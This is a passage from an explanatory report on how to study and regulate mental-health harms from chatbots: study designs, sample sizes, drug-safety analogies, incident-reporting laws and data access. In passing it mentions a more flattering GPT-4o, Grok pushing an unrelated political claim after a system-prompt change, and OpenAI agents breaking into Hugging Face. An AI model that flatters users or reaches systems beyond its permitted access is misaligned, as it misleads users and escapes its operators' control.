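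One study with some of these features was due to begin in 2026. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford planned to compare the chat logs of people with mental illness to their medical histories and treatment records (UCSF, 2026). Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist on the team, hopes to find patterns that predict a crisis. But because everyone in the study is already ill, it can't measure how often users in general become ill.

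The main weakness of such cohorts is that most people either do not take part or drop out. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, and only 237 (21%) shared their chat histories, although the researchers offered $20 for them. Medical patients may be somewhat more willing. For *Using online search activity for earlier detection of gynaecological malignancy*, researchers approached 844 people and obtained usable Google searches from 235 (28%), some of whom turned out to have cancer.

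Studies lose more people during follow-up. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) enrolled 1,182 Character.AI users, but only 439 (37%) completed a second survey about a year later. The study linked sustained companionship with lower well-being. It sensibly kept 108 people who had stopped using chatbots in the analysis, but the outcomes of the 743 who did not complete the second survey are unknown. If five of those 743 had been hospitalised and none of the 439 had, the study would have recorded no hospitalisations.

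Both companion studies used the Heckman correction, a statistical method that models people's chance of taking part together with the outcome and uses the relationship between the two to adjust the result. It works best when something affects whether people take part but not how they are doing, such as the number of reminders they happened to receive. Without such a factor, the correction depends heavily on assumptions that researchers cannot test with the data.

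Researchers also have to decide when to ask participants for their chat logs. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people talk to Replika and asked for their conversations only at the end, because people may write differently if they know someone will read their messages. But by then the outcome can influence who agrees. Someone who has had a humiliating delusion may refuse, and someone who has died can't consent. For rare and serious harms, it is probably better to ask at the start, even if this changes what some participants write.

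### Comparing cases with controls

Cohort studies are inefficient for rare outcomes. If 27 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year, as Jongsma and colleagues estimated, researchers would have to follow about 740,000 people for a year to find 200 cases. A case-control study starts with 200 people who became ill and compares them with similar people from the same population who did not.

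In an invented example, 60 of 200 patients with a first psychotic episode had used a chatbot heavily in the three months before their first symptoms, compared with 30 of 200 controls:

odds ratio = (60 ÷ 140) ÷ (30 ÷ 170) = 2.4

For a rare illness, this odds ratio is close to the relative risk, so heavy users would be about 2.4 times as likely to become ill. With 400 people in the study, chance alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 1.5 to 4.

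Because the researchers decided how many cases and controls to include, they need to combine the study's results with the known overall rate of 27 per 100,000 to estimate the rate in each group. If 15% of the population are heavy users, as among the controls, the rate would be about 54 per 100,000 in heavy users and 22 in everyone else. If the chatbot caused the whole difference, it would cause about one extra case a year for every 3,100 heavy users.

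Memory can distort the result. Relatives who want to understand a breakdown may search the patient's phone, but no one has the same reason to search a control's phone. Dated logs would solve this if both groups supplied them. Choosing controls is also difficult. Volunteers from an online panel would probably use chatbots more than average, which could hide a real risk. Elderly patients in the same hospital would use them less, which could make it look as if chatbots carry a risk when they don't.

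### Heavy and light weeks in the same person

Heavy users differ from light users in many ways, including loneliness, family history and sleep. Comparing different periods in the same person's life controls for factors that stay constant, such as genes and childhood.

Suppose 100 people are observed for 50 weeks, and each has one psychotic episode in that time. Each person uses a chatbot heavily for 10 of the weeks and lightly for the other 40. If heavy use made no difference, about 20 of the episodes would begin in heavy weeks. If 40 begin in heavy weeks, the rate in those weeks is 2.7 times the rate in light weeks ((40 ÷ 10) ÷ (60 ÷ 40)).

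This design is very vulnerable to reverse causation, where the illness leads to the chatbot use. Sarma told UCSF about a patient who takes many showers when becoming manic, though the showers don't cause the mania. Researchers could check the order of events with sleep data from a watch or phone. If chatbot use rises only after sleep drops sharply, the increase may be an early symptom, though it could still make the illness worse.

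The same problem can hide benefits. People who open a chatbot mainly in bad weeks will seem worse off when they use it, even if it helps. The design is also unsuitable for harms that build up over years, because a person who has gradually lost touch with friends is still isolated in weeks when they use the chatbot less.

### When a chatbot changes

A company that changes its chatbot at different times in different places can create a natural experiment. Suppose it releases a more flattering model in one region three months before another. Psychiatric emergencies rise from 50 to 56 per 100,000 people in the first region and from 48 to 51 in the second. If both regions would otherwise have followed the same trend, the model accounts for three of the six extra emergencies per 100,000 in the first region, and shared causes such as news coverage and the season account for the rest. Unlike a comparison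 of heavy and light users, this estimate does not depend on who chose to use the chatbot more.

The main weakness is the assumption that regions share a trend, since a company may launch first where use is already growing fastest. It may also change several features on the same day. Many people in each region will not use the chatbot, which dilutes the measured effect.

Some changes are too brief to study this way. If 500 million people had used the most flattering version of GPT-4o for four days, and it had doubled the rate of a harm that normally affects 1 in 100,000 people a year, it would have caused about 55 extra cases, scattered around the world. Italy had a longer interruption when its data protection authority effectively kept ChatGPT out of the country for most of April 2023, but far fewer people confided in chatbots then.

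Researchers would also need the date of each event, not the date someone reported it. The self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied reached the AI Incident Database after an average delay of 170 days.

### Randomised trials

Random assignment deals with all of these problems. But most people who want a chatbot already have one, so researchers would learn little about people who have relied on one for years from a trial that gives chatbots to new users. They can instead pay existing users to stop.

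Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, and enforced this by blocking more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect. That group also saw more people in person. Emotional state and general well-being did not differ significantly between the groups. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so even practical use may slightly reduce contact with other people.

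Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was larger, at 0.16 standard deviations, but less reliable. By then 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group were still answering, so dropout could explain part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This probably excluded many of those most attached to their chatbots, who may have the most to gain or lose.

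Other trials assign people a topic. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people who discussed emotional issues with an AI for a month had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. Versions of the AI that tried to build a relationship with users temporarily improved users' mood but had no lasting benefit for their well-being.

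Assigning a topic can also change what a trial measures. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a four-week trial in which 43% of conversations were about emotional support when the researchers assigned personal topics, compared with about 10% when people could discuss anything. Letting people choose their topics therefore produces little data on emotional support, the use that matters most here, while assigning personal topics brings in many people who would never have chosen that use. The paper's title suggests that choice makes a difference. In the Replika trial, the researchers asked participants not to tell the chatbot anything sensitive, for security reasons. This may have ruled out some of the most helpful and most harmful conversations.

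### How many people a study needs

If a study follows *n* people and none of them suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. At a rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. To exclude a rate above 1 in 10,000, a study needs about 30,000 people and no cases. In the trial of a Google chatbot that Reiter describes, physicians stopped none of 100 sessions, so up to about 3% of such sessions could still be bad enough to stop.

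Comparing two groups takes many more people. For a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two small rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual approximation is:

people per group = 7.85 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Aim | People needed, each followed for a year |
|---|---|
| Exclude a harm above 1 in 1,000, if no cases occur | 3,000 |
| Exclude a harm above 1 in 10,000, if no cases occur | 30,000 |
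| Exclude a harm above 1 in 100,000, if no cases occur | 300,000 |
| Detect a doubling of new psychotic disorders, from 27 per 100,000 | 87,000 per group |
| Detect a doubling of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 per group |
| Detect a 10% rise in suicides, from 14 per 100,000 | 12 million per group |

The rule of 3/*n* works only for outcomes that hardly ever happen without a chatbot. Among 30,000 people with average risk, about four would die by suicide in a year anyway, so a study of that size would probably find at least one death. The rule also assumes that researchers detect every case. If they detect only half, they need 60,000 people to get the same upper limit.

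Studies would need to start with even more people because some decline to take part and others drop out. If 21% of users agree to share their logs and 37% of those remain after a year, as in the two Character.AI studies, researchers would have to approach about 390,000 people to end up with 30,000. Linking health records would help, because people who ignore a survey still appear in hospital data.

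Studying suicide attempts instead of deaths would also help. According to Singichetti and colleagues, an estimated 2.9 million Americans aged 12 and over said they had attempted suicide in 2024, roughly 59 people for every suicide death. A trial with 235,000 people in each group would be far larger than any mental health chatbot trial so far, but a company with a billion users could fill both groups by enrolling about one user in 2,000.

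### Counting benefits in the same people

A trial large enough to detect an average benefit can be far too small to rule out rare but serious harms. With 175 people in each group, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.3 standard deviations, the average that Zhang and colleagues found across 14 trials. But if none of the 175 chatbot users came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.7%, or about 1 in 60.

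A fair comparison has to look for benefits and harms in the same people, over the same period and with equal effort. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and Sarma, 2026) partly did this with users of Ash, a mental health chatbot. It tracked changes in their daily functioning over the first four weeks and checked for possible harms such as an inflated view of oneself. But it compared users only with their earlier selves, and because they started with below-average life satisfaction, some would probably have improved anyway. Some of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

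Outcomes that a chatbot could make either more or less common are particularly useful to measure. Suppose a trial gives 200,000 people access to a chatbot for a year and compares them with 200,000 people without access, 400 of whom attempt suicide. If the chatbot prevents 120 attempts in the first group and causes 40, that group will have 320. The trial would show the net reduction of 80, but not the 40 attempts that the chatbot caused. To find a group for whom the chatbot does more harm than good, such as people with a history of psychosis, researchers would have to choose the group before seeing the results and enrol enough of its members to analyse separately.

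## The reporting rules and data access that surveillance would need

Most of these study designs depend on records that only the companies hold, such as who used which version of a chatbot and when. Regulators could require companies to report some of this information and let outsiders check it. Drug regulators have collected reports of harm since the 1960s and found early on that reports alone were not enough.

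### How drug regulators use voluntary reports

After the thalidomide disaster, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark were the first to set up systems for reporting side effects, according to *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*. A doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects a drug caused a reaction fills in a form about the patient, the drug and what happened. They don't have to prove the connection. The British form is called a Yellow Card, and the American system is MedWatch.

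Regulators then look for drugs with an unusually large share of reports about one reaction:

proportional reporting ratio = share of the drug's reports that mention the reaction ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it

Suppose a regulator has 200 reports about a new drug, and 20 of them (10%) mention liver failure. If 1% of the reports about other drugs mention it, the proportional reporting ratio is 10. *Use of proportional reporting ratios* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) treated a ratio of at least 2, with at least three cases and a sufficiently strong statistical result, as a signal, meaning a reason to investigate.

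A signal doesn't measure how often the drug causes liver failure, because the 20 reports could come from 10,000 patients or 10 million. The ratio can also rise without any new cases of liver failure. If doctors had not reported 100 of the drug's headaches, the 20 liver reports would have made up 20% of the drug's reports instead of 10%.

Most adverse drug reactions also go unreported. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared voluntary reports with the reactions found by intensive monitoring. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. At the median, 60 reports to a regulator would suggest 1,000 reactions (60 ÷ 0.06). At 82% and 98%, they would suggest 333 and 3,000.

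Serious reactions were not consistently better reported. In general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it was 95% even for serious reactions. *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared Yellow Cards with British hospital records for 20 kinds of reaction. Depending on the reaction, the number of reports ranged from 0 to 130% of hospital cases, and the figure above 100% suggests that hospital records missed some cases too. Regulators therefore can't correct their counts by multiplying them all by the same number.

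Publicity can quickly change the number of reports. In 2007 a manufacturer changed the inactive ingredients of a thyroid medicine in New Zealand but kept the active ingredient the same. *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) describes how the authorities, who had received 14 reports of side effects in 30 years, received more than 1,400 in the next 18 months, amid heavy media coverage. Some patients may have reacted to the new tablets, but a roughly 2,000-fold rise in reports per year was not evidence of a 2,000-fold rise in harm.

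### What an active system added

In 2007 Congress told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to build a system for monitoring drugs without waiting for reports. The system, Sentinel, uses records held by health insurers and hospitals. The FDA sends these organisations a question, and each one analyses its own data and returns only summary results. The records show who received a drug and who later went to hospital, so the FDA can calculate the rate of hospitalisation among people who received it.

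An early test concerned dabigatran, a blood thinner that went on sale in the United States in 2010. The FDA received many reports of serious bleeding, which made the drug look more dangerous than warfarin, the older standard treatment. *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013) used Sentinel's pilot version to compare new users of the two drugs and found that bleeding in the brain or gut was about twice as common with warfarin. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding and had little reason to report another case, whereas bleeding on a new drug seemed worth reporting. The analysis did not adjust for differences between the two groups of patients, so it could not prove that dabigatran was safer, but it showed that the reports were a poor guide to which drug's users bled more often.

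### What carries over to chatbots

Voluntary reports could alert regulators to kinds of harm nobody had thought to look for. A reporting ratio could show that delusions make up an unusually large share of the reports about one chatbot. But the ratio compares products, so it would miss a harm that is equally common with all of them. News stories about delusions in one chatbot's users would also raise that chatbot's ratio, as the news from New Zealand raised the count for the thyroid medicine.

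Exposure is much harder to measure for chatbots than for drugs. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) could compare voluntary reports with an active study because both gave reactions per 10,000 daily doses of eye drops. A chatbot has no standard dose, and an hour of conversation may be about a recipe or about suicide. Sentinel can identify who took dabigatran because pharmacies billed insurers for it, but ChatGPT use creates no prescription or insurance record.

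A company can change a chatbot overnight without renaming it, whereas a pill usually stays the same for years. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give the example of Grok, which began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025. A change to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives with every conversation, caused this behavior. A user who reported a harm would probably write only "Grok", so the company would have to add the exact version and system prompt from its logs.

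Reporting systems can come close to complete coverage under good conditions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a study of nine American industries, cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the aviation regulator. Reports come through one central system and at least ten others. Most harmful conversations are harder to recognise than a bird strike, but chatbot regulators could also use several routes, taking reports from clinicians, coroners and relatives as well as users.

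Companies would need to accept reports too. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had reported a product problem told the shop or service provider, but only 10% told a government agency. If people report chatbot problems the same way, most complaints will stay with the company unless it has to pass them on.

### The rules in late 2026

No major law yet requires the information needed to calculate a rate of harm from chatbot advice:

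| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Is exposure included? | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | Not required | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (little effect before December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident that the system probably caused | Not required | Not required |
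| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of the largest models | Catastrophic harm, a security breach or loss of control | Not required | Not the individual reports |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developers of the largest models | Similar to SB 53 | Not required | Not the individual reports |
| California SB 243 (reports from July 2027) | Operators of companion chatbots | A yearly deadline | Not required | Yes, on a state website |

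Article 55 of the EU AI Act is the broadest of these rules. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These incidents include deaths and serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. The office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

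It is still unclear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about a security incident known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) considers that another incident was reportable, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the platform Hugging Face, but warns that future ones may not be. If lawyers can disagree about whether break-ins must be reported, they will disagree even more about a user who has slowly become dependent on a chatbot.

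Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or education. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because people ask it about their marriage or medication. Providers must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone has died, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. Draft guidance would also count indirect harm, such as a wrong medical analysis that leads a doctor to make a harmful decision, according to Latham & Watkins. But a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so Article 73 has little effect until then.

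The American frontier AI laws are much narrower. Mengesha and colleagues note that SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to only a handful of developers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Because the harm must come from a single incident, 60 suicides after 60 separate conversations would not qualify.

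SB 243 is the only law in the table written for companion chatbots. From July 2027, operators must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and describe how they respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data. But the number of referrals does not measure harm. It can rise because the chatbot has more users or has become better at recognising a crisis, and an operator whose chatbot never refers anyone would report zero even if users were in crisis.

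Other chatbot laws also don't require companies to report rates. New York's separate law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a procedure for responding to suicidal users but no report on how often companies use it. China requires companies to give users a way to report problems and to tell the government about "illegal content", according to Wei and Heim. A chatbot's bad advice about a marriage is usually legal, so companies would not have to tell the government about it under that rule.

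If someone stops taking a prescribed drug on a chatbot's advice and ends up in hospital, Article 55 might cover the case, but only if the chatbot runs on a sufficiently capable model and the company learns what happened. If the chatbot were a small companion app built on a less capable model, the hospital stay would almost certainly fall outside every law in the table. Whichever model the chatbot uses, those laws would almost certainly not cover someone who follows its advice and loses $5,000 on a tax mistake or gradually stops seeing friends.

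### A minimum data set

A useful report would start with a case definition. Mengesha and colleagues suggest phrasing it as a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts, and over what period. For example, among users aged 13 to 17 who discuss their mental health with a chatbot, how many does it encourage each quarter to stop taking prescribed medication? Regulators could then compare companies that answer the same question.

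They would then need to report at least the following every quarter:

| Item | What the company reports | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case definition | The shared definition, and any change to it | A broader definition looks like more harm |
| Exposure | Users and conversations, by age group and exact version, with a separate count for personal advice | Growth in use looks like growth in danger |
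| Classifier error | How many flagged and unflagged conversations people checked, and how many the software had got wrong | False alarms can outnumber real cases |
| Outcomes | Deaths, hospital stays and other harms the company learned of, plus a follow-up of randomly chosen users | Harmful replies stand in for harmed people |
| Benefits | Improvement, useful referrals and problems solved, from the same follow-up | Only harms have a chance of being counted |

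Companies should report cases and exposure by age group and version together, because separate totals can mislead. In this invented example, teenagers have four times the adult risk with both versions of a chatbot, and a user-month means one person using it for one month:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Adult user-months | 45 million | 10 million |
| Adult cases | 1,800 | 400 |
| Teenage user-months | 5 million | 10 million |
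| Teenage cases | 800 | 1,600 |
| All cases | 2,600 | 2,000 |
| All cases per 100,000 user-months | 5.2 | 10 |

Version A has more cases, but version B has almost twice the overall rate because a larger share of its users are teenagers. The two versions are equally dangerous for a user of a given age, with 4 cases per 100,000 user-months among adults and 16 among teenagers. Companies may not know their users' ages, however. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report by the US standards agency NIST, lists poor knowledge of who the users are as a gap in current monitoring. Companies that estimate age from conversations would also have to report the error in those estimates.

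The NIST report, based on three workshops and 87 papers, found no settled way to measure benefits. Pop-up surveys would probably work poorly, since one participant expected most people to ignore them and mainly unhappy users to answer. A company could instead invite a random sample of users, ask them the same questions about benefit and harm a month later, and publish the response rate. Health agencies would have to supply the background rates for comparison.

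### Privacy, auditors and research access

The strongest objection to monitoring is that it could itself do harm. People confide in chatbots because they expect nobody else to read the conversation, and some would stop asking for help if they believed a regulator might read it.

Most of the minimum data set consists of counts, which a company can produce without handing over any conversations. Counts can still identify people when groups are small, so statistical agencies often withhold figures based on only a few cases. Withholding these figures would hide some of the harms that matter most. If a companion app has 200,000 teenage users and 1 in 100,000 suffers a serious harm each year, the expected number is two cases a year. The regulator might have to combine several years or several similar apps before publishing anything. Removing names is also not enough to protect users. The NIST report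 quotes a warning that timestamps and details in an incident report could help someone identify the user.

Outsiders need to read some conversations, because a company's counts depend on the accuracy of the software that produced them. Independent auditors could check a random sample on the company's premises, under a duty of confidentiality, and take away only the error rates. The sample would have to be large. If auditors read 30,000 unflagged conversations and found no missed cases, the true share of missed cases could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, or 10,000 cases among 100 million unflagged conversations. Limiting the check to users who had agreed to it would protect privacy better, but those users may differ from the rest.

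The AI Office already has some of the necessary powers. When a company's AI system runs on that company's general-purpose model, as ChatGPT does, the amended Act lets the Office order access, appoint independent auditors and make the company keep data, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. But the Office may use the information only to apply the Act, so these powers will not give researchers a new source of data.

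Researchers could get access through a system like Sentinel. The company would keep the conversations, researchers would send in their analysis, and only tables would come out. A trusted third party could link consenting users to their hospital records and remove their names before anyone analysed the data. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study certain risks. A similar right for chatbots would let researchers ask questions that a company would rather not answer, which voluntary cooperation can't guarantee.

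### Small companies

Reporting costs money, and several participants in NIST's workshops named cost as a barrier to monitoring. OpenAI can pay people to check a classifier, but a five-person company that makes a companion app may not be able to. EU lawmakers accepted a version of this argument in the Digital Omnibus, which extended simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines from small companies to somewhat larger ones, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

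Exempting small companies completely would create a new selection effect. Their chatbots might well be the riskiest per user, since a small company can have weaker safeguards and attract people whom larger companies turn away. A reasonable compromise would be to require every company to report its user numbers and the deaths or hospital stays it learns about, but to require random follow-ups and audited classifiers only from companies with more than a certain number of users. Regulators could supply a shared classifier and pay for occasional checks of smaller apps. The rates for small apps would be less precise, but the data would include them.

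### Legal risk

An honest report can become evidence in a lawsuit, which gives companies a reason not to look for harm. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms sometimes keep fewer records because they fear litigation. They also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

Aviation has the best-known solution. Pilots and other staff can report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because NASA does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone, with some exceptions. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. But when the railways copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies took part. AI companies may be equally reluctant, since they compete fiercely and guard technical details that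 investigators would need.

Protecting reports can also keep evidence from victims who need it. Wei and Heim point out that a single system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, since the threat of a fine discourages reporting, and they suggest that separate systems may be necessary. Employees could report near misses confidentially to an agency that cannot impose penalties, while companies would have to report deaths and serious injuries to a regulator that can. The law could bar plaintiffs from using a confidential report but still let them obtain the underlying conversations. The European Commission has taken a smaller step by stating that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

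Penalties for not reporting also matter, as does a precise rule for when a company must report. When some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also stolen the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. A chatbot law that required reports only when a company had "confirmed" that its product caused a harm would have a similar loophole, because the company could avoid reporting by never investigating.

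### Too many reports

If even a tiny share of a billion users reported annoyances, those reports could bury the serious cases. Most early complaints about ChatGPT to the US Federal Trade Commission, for example, were about matters such as subscriptions. But if the threshold for reporting were high, regulators would again hear about deaths and little else.

Reports of incidents that harmed nobody can still be useful. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A chatbot that tells a user to double a dose has made the same mistake whether or not a pharmacist catches it, and such near misses are much more common than deaths.

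Regulators could examine every report of a death or hospital stay, and a random sample of the rest. If 100,000 minor reports arrived in a year, reading 1,000 chosen at random would be enough to estimate the share that concerned bad medical advice to within about three percentage points. Regulators would still need the random follow-up to find out how often users in general receive such advice.
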